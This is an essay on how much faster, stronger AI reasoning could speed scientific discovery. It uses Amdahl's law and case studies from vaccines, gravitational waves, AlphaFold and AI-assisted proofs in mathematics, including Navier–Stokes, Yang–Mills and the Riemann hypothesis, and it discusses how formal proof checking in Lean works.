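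Bloom and colleagues replied that linear growth strengthens their case, because it makes exponential growth even harder to sustain. That is correct for economists asking whether incomes can keep growing at 2% a year, but it doesn't show whether a physicist today learns less about the world in a year than one did in 1930. Estimates in years of ordinary progress, like those in the first table of this section, avoid part of the problem because they compare a larger community with the same community at its normal size. They still depend on *λ* and on how fast research effort would have grown anyway.

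Studying one field at a time causes a different error, because it leaves out new fields. A study of mechanical gears in 1900 would have missed transistors. Researchers who study a single field will usually find that progress gets harder, since they start from a field that was once young and promising. Bloom himself has said that individual areas are bound to slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear to make up for it. Including new fields requires measuring the whole economy, which means relying on TFP despite its faults.

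Extra research effort can also bring unusually high returns in a young field. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which is probably faster than the research effort behind it has grown. But the number of researchers is especially uncertain in a new field. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count starts from almost nothing and so grows much faster than a broad one, which makes the returns look lower.

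Stockfish, an open-source chess program, provides a small example of a reset. From 2013, its developers gradually reduced the computing it needed to reach a given strength. In 2020 its efficiency jumped when they adopted neural networks. Anyone who had fitted the equation to the earlier years would not have predicted the jump. A count of chess programmers would also have left out Yu Nasu, who developed that type of network for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

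## Separating the delays that better thinking would remove

Adding researchers to a field gives it more of the same kind of thinking. A stronger reasoner would bring better and perhaps much faster thinking, but this would shorten only the part of a discovery that people spend thinking. The rest of the time goes to coordinating steps, such as applying for grants, recruiting patients or persuading a sceptical field, and to waiting steps, whose pace depends on the outside world, such as the days cells take to grow or the years builders take to finish a detector.

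Thinking time is the time that would have been saved if everyone involved had understood at once what the available evidence implied. Coordinating time is the further time that would have been saved if nobody had needed money, permission or persuasion. The rest is waiting. Hardly any of Mendel's 34 years were waiting, since his evidence was in print. Geologists spent most of continental drift's 56 years waiting for measurements of old rocks and the sea floor, though part of that wait was also coordination, because somebody had to pay for the ships.

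### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The formula that bears his name works for research as well. If a share *p* of a project's time is thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes 90% of the time, making it a hundred times faster makes the whole process about 9 times faster (1 / (0.1 + 0.009)). If thinking takes 50% of the time, the whole process becomes about 2 times faster.

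| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If thinking were about a hundred times faster, a ten-year project with nine years of thinking would take a year and about a month. Bostrom's emulation, running at a million times human speed, would save only about one month more, because the remaining year is not spent thinking.

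The law assumes that a faster thinker goes through the same steps as before, but a better thinker may also need fewer experiments. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. A reasoner that thinks 100 times faster would make the project about twice as fast. If it also needed only a fifth of the experiments, the project would be about 9.5 times faster. So, at least in experimental science, the speedup depends more on how much evidence a stronger reasoner needs than on how fast it thinks.

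The law also applies to a single project, while a field runs thousands at once. Running more projects in parallel produces more results per year, with some loss from duplication, but no single project finishes sooner.

### Designing a vaccine in two days

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the NIH had settled the design of their vaccine. US regulators authorised it on 18 December, ten days after Britain began using a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech.

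| Moderna's vaccine in 2020 | Finished | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 13 January | 2 |
| Making and shipping the first trial doses | 24 February | 42 |
| Preparing the first injection | 16 March | 21 |
| Early trials, and preparing the large one | 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its first result | 16 November | 112 |
| Final analysis and authorisation | 18 December | 32 |

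A reasoner that produced the design instantly would have saved two of the 342 days, or 0.6%. The other steps included some thinking but were mostly waiting. Volunteers in the large trial received two doses 28 days apart, and the trial's statisticians then had to wait until enough of the 30,000 participants had caught the virus in everyday life. The first result was based on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group.

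Still, some of that waiting was a choice. Regulators could have let doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, which would have given an answer sooner but put the volunteers at risk. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. The US regulator did move that fast in 2022. It asked companies at the end of June to update their boosters for new variants and authorised the new versions at the end of August, relying largely on antibody measurements and animal data. It could do so because the 2020 trials had already shown that vaccines of this type worked.

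The two-day design also relied on earlier work. By 2017, scientists studying MERS, a related virus, had learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and Moderna used the same method.

### A century to detect gravitational waves

Einstein predicted in 1916 that moving masses send out ripples in space and time. Physicists detected them on 14 September 2015, 99 years later, with LIGO, a pair of American observatories that send laser beams along tunnels four kilometres long. The wave changed the length of those tunnels by a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

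For 41 years after Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, theorists weren't sure they were real. In 1936 Einstein wrote a paper arguing that they did not exist, and an anonymous referee found the mistake. At a conference in 1957, Richard Feynman and others convinced most people that the waves were real. They imagined a passing wave pushing beads along a sticky rod. Friction would warm the rod, so the wave must carry energy. Fifteen years later, in 1972, Rainer Weiss worked out in detail how a laser instrument could distinguish the waves from other vibrations. Prototypes and arguments over funding took another 22 years, and building, running and upgrading LIGO took 21 more.

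Adding up years of thinking overstates what faster thinking could save when a later step depends on tools from another field. If the first 56 years had been pure thinking, a reasoner a hundred times faster would have finished them in about seven months, and the detection would have come around 1960. But LIGO needed a laser, and Theodore Maiman built the first one only that year. If the design had been ready on that day, and funding and construction had taken as long as they did, LIGO would have found the waves in about 2003, saving 12 of the 99 years. A stronger reasoner might have brought the laser forward too, since Einstein had described the effect it depends on by 1917. But it would then have needed better mirrors, vacuum pumps and electronics, each with its own delays.

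Physicists also thought very little about the question during most of the 41 years of doubt. Few of them worked on general relativity at the time, so the delay came from neglect, and a reasoner free to work on the problem would have removed it easily.

Physicists believed in gravitational waves long before the first direct detection in 2015. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of neutron stars orbiting each other, and by the end of the decade observations showed the orbit shrinking at the rate general relativity predicts for a system losing energy to gravitational waves. Better inference from an unexpected source brought acceptance forward by more than thirty years but did not shorten the wait for a direct detection.

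### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists usually need the shape to understand how the protein works. Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s showed that, for many proteins, the order of the amino acids is enough to determine the shape. But nobody could reliably predict the shape from that order, so laboratories measured shapes one at a time, often over months or years.

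Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting protein shapes on proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100, and the organisers treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, the best methods scored around 40 for a decade. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, reached about 58 in 2018, and its successor reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all the proteins. The network compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Positions that tend to change together are often in contact, and the network uses such clues to build a three-dimensional model. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured in half a century.

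Better inference did remove this delay, but only because scientists had first spent decades measuring protein structures. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists started in 1971 with seven. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, measuring them cost about $17 billion. In 1980 the archive held fewer than a hundred, so a stronger reasoner then would have had to calculate shapes from the physics of atoms, and nobody knows whether that would have been practical.

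AlphaFold has sped up the steps that use its predictions directly. Crystallographers, who work out a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, need a first guess at the shape to interpret their data, and AlphaFold provides it. In November 2025 DeepMind cited an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new measured structures. Early users may have been unusually productive anyway. But if AlphaFold caused the whole gain by making one step instant, Amdahl's law implies that the step had taken about 29% of their time. Protein design has gained more. Laboratories used to screen thousands of candidates or more to find one protein that stuck to a chosen target. Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported in 2025 that BindCraft, a program that runs AlphaFold in reverse to design such proteins, succeeded with 10% to 100% of its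 designs, depending on the target.

Medicines have not arrived faster yet. By AlphaFold's fifth anniversary, no drug that began with one of its predictions had reached the market. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have a drug in trials by the end of that year. A year later, he moved the target to the end of 2026. Insilico Medicine, which used other AI tools, chose a candidate drug for a lung disease in early 2021 after about 18 months of work. In June 2025 it published the results of its first trial of the drug's effectiveness, which had 71 patients, and larger trials still have to follow.

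### How much evidence good inference needs

AlphaFold raises the question of how many other answers could be found in data that people have already collected. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks there are a great many. In a series of essays from May 2008, he argued that scientists demand far more evidence than good reasoning requires.

Part of his case is about human error. In *Faster Than Science* he writes that scientists change their minds for bad reasons, such as wanting company, as well as good ones, and that every unjustified shift takes extra evidence to reverse. As a result, he argues, academic science as a whole processes evidence very inefficiently, and some debates drag on for decades because the side in power keeps raising its demands.

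Yudkowsky's more original argument concerns where hypotheses come from. Suppose the right theory is one of the roughly 4.3 billion equations that 32 bits can specify, all equally likely at first. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. Raising the true equation to a probability of 10% takes about 29 bits, while going from 10% to 90% takes only about six more. Yudkowsky argues that a scientist who seriously suggests the right equation must therefore have already used most of the evidence needed to identify it, before the experiment that convinces everyone else. By comparison, an experimental result that chance would produce once in 10,000 tries provides at most about 13 bits.

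The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that one person supplied the 29 bits by good reasoning. If thousands of people each guess with a small chance of success, someone will also suggest the right equation, and in retrospect they will look as if they had known. Yudkowsky replies that random guessing in a space this large would take far too long. That is true, but most scientists guess among the possibilities that others haven't ruled out, so the community may have supplied many of the bits.

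His main example is general relativity. In *Einstein's Speed* he describes Einstein as working from almost no new data. Einstein looked at the known laws of physics, inferred what kind of law nature seems to use, and found the law of gravity that fitted that pattern. According to the original essay, Einstein worked for several years without making a mistake that he needed evidence to correct, and used the orbit of Mercury only as a check at the end.

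But in late 1912 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had already come very close to the final theory. *The Challenge of Editing Einstein's Scientific Manuscripts* reports that Einstein's notebook contains the correct equations in approximate form. He rejected them on physical grounds, which *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) calls an error of judgement that delayed him by almost three years. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used his replacement equations to calculate Mercury's orbit, by nearly the same method he used in 1915, as *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) points out. They found an extra turn of 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the detour in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay and added that the wrong figure for Mercury was one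 of the main reasons Einstein turned back. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

Data helped Einstein correct his mistake, so reasoning alone was not enough even for him. But he had the equations in 1912 and the bad result for Mercury in 1913, and he did not change course until November 1915. He spent none of that delay waiting for data. A stronger reasoner with the same papers would probably have saved most of those three years.

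Yudkowsky makes his boldest claim in *That Alien Message*, where he concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He argues from a story in which very clever people receive three frames of an alien video, ten years apart, and work out much of the physics of the aliens' universe from them. The theoretical limit is high, because each bit of data can be expected to eliminate up to half of the remaining possibilities, and one of the frames in his story contains over four million bits. *Changing the Definition of Science* sketches how the reasoner would reach general relativity. It would see the apple fall, arrive at Newton's laws, object that they let distant bodies act on each other directly, and look for a theory that avoids this.

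The blogger titotal examined the claim in 2023 and objected that Newton's gravity takes far fewer symbols to write down than Einstein's, so a reasoner that prefers simple theories has no reason to go beyond Newton's. The video of the apple doesn't provide a reason either, because relativity changes the apple's motion by roughly a billionth or less. Over a one-metre fall that is at most about a nanometre, while one pixel of the video covers perhaps a millimetre. Yudkowsky grants in his essay that a bit carries no information about a quantity it doesn't vary with, so four million bits about an apple's colour and outline can't help a reasoner choose between two theories that predict the same picture.

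This seems to me to rule out the idea that a few frames could establish general relativity, but Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would consider it. To choose between the theories, the reasoner would need evidence like the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had published that in 1859, so a reasoner with access to a library would have been much better placed than one with only a webcam. Yudkowsky also bases his standard on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. It requires infinite computing power, so it sets a limit on what data could reveal but doesn't show how close any real system could get to that limit.

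His examples come from physics, where the published data are unusually clean. In the social sciences, about half of the claims that SCORE tested did not replicate, and a perfect reasoner who had read every paper would still need new experiments to know which half to believe. It could guess better than people do, but it would not have the negative results that were never published.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

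Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, who are of little use once it runs out of planes. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, exists in millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that would hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
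- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that enormous computing power predicts only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and trial requirements.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei nevertheless expects such AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks talent limits the rate of these discoveries, because the same few researchers often make them, on small budgets and years later than possible. He notes, for example, that biologists had known of the bacterial CRISPR system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could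 edit genes with it.

In that example, better thinking alone might have removed closer to five years of delay than 25. In 1987 biologists had seen only some odd repeated stretches of DNA. In 2005 they proposed that these were part of an immune system, partly because databases by then contained enough virus genomes to find matches. They confirmed this in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012.

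Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments have to be repeated a certain number of times and each takes a minimum amount of time. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since many projects can run in parallel. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that helps three times as much needs about a ninth as many patients.

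The strongest objection to Amodei's forecast is that it needs every step in a long sequence to become short. If each generation of biological tools takes ten years to lead to the next, 50 to 100 years contain five to ten generations. Fitting them into 5 to 10 years leaves about a year for each, including any trials in patients that the next generation depends on. Running more projects at once doesn't help, because each generation has to wait for the one before. The Covid vaccines show that one year is possible when the effect is large, the disease is common and governments remove obstacles. It isn't possible for ageing, where the effects take decades to appear, and Amodei concedes that AI might double the human lifespan within those 5 to 10 years without anyone being able to tell.

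Critics on the forum LessWrong made the opposite complaint about Amodei's essay. One pointed out that he seems to assume, without giving a reason, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Another argued that smarter systems would build robots or molecular machines that speed up the experiments themselves by a factor of ten or more. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote, where he expects AI to improve itself but thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will become the limit. Robots could replace slow human hands and would shorten many laboratory steps, but they would not make mice age faster.

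Amodei's later writing has made the critics' assumption more relevant. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he keeps the same definition of powerful AI, but in a passage that Lockwood quotes he writes that AI may be only one or two years from autonomously building its own next generation. This doesn't contradict the footnote, since a faster and smarter reasoner still gains little where 90% of the time is spent waiting. It would gain most in subjects where nearly all the time is spent thinking, most clearly mathematics.

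## Comparing the community with AI systems in mathematics

Mathematics has almost no waiting steps, since mathematicians don't need patients, cell cultures or telescopes. Its results are also easier to compare than those of other sciences, because mathematicians know when a famous problem was posed and usually end up agreeing on whether a proof is correct.

The age of a problem overstates how much work people put into it. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, but according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear way to solve it. They were partly waiting for ideas from other parts of mathematics, much as LIGO's designers needed the laser. But those ideas also came from thinking, so a strong enough reasoner could have had them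 earlier.

### How long famous proofs waited for a verdict

Until recently, mathematicians checked almost every proof by reading it. In four famous cases this took years, and mathematicians still don't agree on whether one of those proofs is correct.

| Problem | Posed | Proof announced | Verdict | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | About 1637 | 1993, Andrew Wiles | Published in 1995, after a repair | 2 years |
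| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2002–2003, Grigori Perelman | Experts agreed by 2006 | 3 to 4 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 1611 | 1998, Thomas Hales | Published in 2005, formal proof in 2014 | 7 or 16 years |
| abc conjecture | 1985 | 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki | Most specialists do not accept it | 14 years so far |

Nick Katz, a referee of Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked about a step that turned out not to work. Wiles needed another year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to get around it. Perelman's three papers proving the Poincaré conjecture came to about 70 pages and left out many details. Teams of experts spent about three years writing much longer accounts and found no serious mistake.

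Hales proved that nobody can pack equal spheres more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. His proof relied on extensive computer calculation. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain but could not check all of the computing. Hales responded by organising a formal proof, which took until 2014. Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture runs to about 500 pages in a language he largely invented. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that a crucial step had a gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him, and the disagreement continued after his own institute's journal published the proof in 2021.

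Checking was sometimes quick. The *Annals of Mathematics* accepted Zhang's paper on prime gaps about five weeks after he submitted it, since experts already knew most of his method. The others seem to have taken longer because few people could follow the argument, more than because it was long.

Formal proof offered a way round this, but for years it was too laborious for everyday use. In December 2020 Scholze publicly asked for help checking one of his own proofs, which he was not entirely sure of, and by the following July a group that included Johan Commelin had confirmed its central part in Lean. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Commelin had worried mathematicians would be indifferent, since they already trusted Scholze. AI systems then took over much of the writing of formal proofs. In early September 2026 Anthropic formalised all of Fermat's Last Theorem, which, according to the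 blog Computational Complexity (2026), "hardly caused a stir".

### From ten test problems to Navier–Stokes

The most controlled test of AI in research mathematics, a project called First Proof, came before the famous results. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes how mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online. Experts then refereed answers from four AI systems that used models publicly available on 28 May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Tao considers most other evidence weaker, because companies announce successes but rarely failures.

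In August OpenAI released ten new results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding them at about $2,000. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly, so part of the credit belonged to people.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a much larger result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, and one of them is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a smooth flow that develops a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite, within a finite time. A smooth outside force acts on this flow, which the prize rules allow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned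 about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the search took about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalising and verifying. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said that people still had to examine the proof.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released results on related equations the same day. They had built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the two men accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If they were right, the 88 hours leave out some of the work.

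### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it published the results it judged significant but not the prompts. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

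If each family answers one problem, the model produced a significant result for about 9% of the problems. If it spent as long on the failures as on the successes, each family took about 32 hours of computing, counting the failures. Both figures are rough, since OpenAI may have left out correct answers that it found dull. Infobae reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because these were so specific, in which case the success rate would mean little.

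About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. People have to find any mistakes in the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one argument that undermined two further papers. The company corrected another 14. These 17 make up 2.4% of the batch, which is a minimum for the share with mistakes because hardly anyone had read most of the papers. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it.

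Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts connected with his specialty and found seven relevant. Only one of the seven had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable.

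### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiment extremely well. Mathematicians want to know whether the theory has a consistent construction, which is the "existence" half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half is the mass gap, the claim that the theory's particles cannot have arbitrarily small mass.

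On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. Instead of publishing the 1,147-page manuscript, OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The committee released the manuscript later that month, after much criticism.

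Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of hype in physics, disputes that this solves half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes existence proofs "by compactness" unless the prover also establishes properties of the limit. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations must approach some limit, but not that the limit behaves as the theory should. Witten calls the result a very important milestone, and Jaffe sits on the committee, so the people who wrote the rule evidently think the work valuable. But the Lean check can't establish whether the result meets the prize's definition.

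### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s*, where the sum itself no longer makes sense. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other points have a real part of exactly ½. This matters for prime numbers because the zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a known smooth formula by at most roughly *x*^*θ*. For *x* = 10²⁴, the error is about 10¹² if *θ* is ½ and about 10²¹ if *θ* is 7/8. Until 2026 nobody had proved any value below 1, and one of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed 7/8.

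In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the problem was no closer to a solution, after Anthropic's model Claude had produced a partial result on a related question. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

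On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalised version covering a family of similar functions. He had begun in earnest on 6 October and had the whole argument 41 days later, on 16 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for a simpler number system, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov constructed an auxiliary polynomial that is zero many times over at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial can only have as many zeros as its degree allows, which limits the number of points. Stepanov used derivatives to check that the zeros repeat, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical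 transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

The machine's written draft of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of a paper he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day.

### What a formal check establishes

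Lean's checking program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic, so nobody needs to trust the person or the AI system that wrote the proof. If an author skips a step, Lean records the omission as an extra assumption, and anyone can list the assumptions a theorem depends on. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did this for Alpöge's proof and found only the three axioms that Lean normally uses (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

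A kernel that reports success can still mislead. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had published four questions that readers should ask about any AI-generated formal proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

| Question | What could go wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what people think it says? | The code proves something easier | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
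| Does the code compile? | Some files are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and exported the same proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | A file quietly changes a definition and makes the theorem trivial | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in Lean | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it |

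Only the first question needs human judgement about mathematics, and for the Riemann hypothesis it was easy. The statement fits in a sentence: if *ζ*(*s*) is zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it 20 months before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the answer. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Any remaining doubt about correctness would have to concern the foundations of mathematics or a failure common to several separately written programs.

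Yang–Mills theory is harder because the objects are complicated and people disagree about what counts as existence. The committee spent most of its effort there checking whether the Lean statement matched the intended claim.

A formal proof also does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues, including Anders Hansen of Cambridge, showed in October that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the argument in its paper. This can easily happen when an AI system translates a written proof into code. The system only has to produce code that compiles, so it may fill a gap in the written argument with a different argument and leave no sign that the original was faulty. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI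 says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The result therefore probably holds, but someone who reads the paper to learn why could be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

Finally, a kernel can't check whether a paper credits earlier work, how many attempts failed, or how much a person contributed. In October, for example, OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat that claim as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results.

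### Why understanding takes longer

Checking the Riemann proof took a day because the work is easy to divide. Computers can check a million small steps in any order that respects their dependencies, and no step requires understanding the whole proof. One of Sutherland's checkers needed less than half an hour. Digestion, the work of explaining the proof, is much harder to divide because a person has to find the few ideas that make the steps work and connect them with what other people know.

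In his lecture, Tao separates the solution of a problem into five stages. Somebody generates a proof, somebody verifies it, somebody writes it up clearly, and other mathematicians digest and accept it. Over many years they then work the result into the textbooks, often with a better proof. Tao calls this last stage canonicalisation and considers it the slowest and most valuable. He expects AI to speed up generation and verification so much that unread proofs pile up at the later stages, which he describes as a change from proof scarcity to proof abundance.

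In his July lecture, published in August, Tao wrote that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. By November they had one, and Alpöge concedes in his note that he released it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tao's rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear expert talk on their result should not publish it.

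Better writing by AI systems would help, though Tao thinks it could also do harm. When people write up a proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark usually shows where they had trouble, so the reader knows where to slow down. Text polished by a machine can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao learned a great deal by struggling through Jean Bourgain's notoriously difficult papers.

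The first week after the Riemann proof suggests that parts of digestion can go faster than Tao feared. By 22 November Rubinstein had written, with three AI systems, a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function alone. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 the length of the original. Every checker that Rubinstein and Sutherland ran accepted it.

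A short formal proof is not an explanation, and Rubinstein's draft leaves its main inequality unproved on paper. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects people to need years to distil the ideas, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and the solution has won general acceptance. Mathematicians accepted within about a day that the theorem is true, so the acceptance lag was short by that measure, but they have only begun waiting for an argument they can teach.

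### Whether the proofs came from a stronger reasoner

In 2026, AI systems settled problems that the scientific community had left open for decades or longer. This could mean they think better than any mathematician, or only that they supplied a lot of competent work very quickly.

The Navier–Stokes result fits the second explanation well. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The agents were also a collective, far larger than any Polymath project.

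Witten explains the Yang–Mills proof in the same way. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, which had no obvious flaw but were very complicated. Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". So the community may have lacked people willing to do the work, rather than someone able to see how to do it. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap, and guesses that its solution is still far off.

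The October manuscripts are harder to explain by the number of agents, if OpenAI's account of them is right. A single agent that settles a research problem in about three hours does work that might take a specialist months. But it could simply be a fast specialist, closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to a mind that is better in kind. Its failure on most of the 4,000 problems is only weak evidence against a large advantage in kind, since people had already failed on many of them and no mathematician has tried them all.

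The Riemann proof makes the best case for a difference in kind between AI systems and the mathematical community. The Italian number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands programme, a vast set of conjectured and proven links between number theory and other fields. Human mathematicians created all of this and had known about Stepanov's method since 1969, but nobody had combined them. A person can master only a few of these subjects. A team can cover more, but its members have to discover which parts of each other's knowledge are relevant, and they often don't. A system with professional-level knowledge of all of them can combine them in ways that no individual can, even if its individual steps are no cleverer than a good mathematician's.

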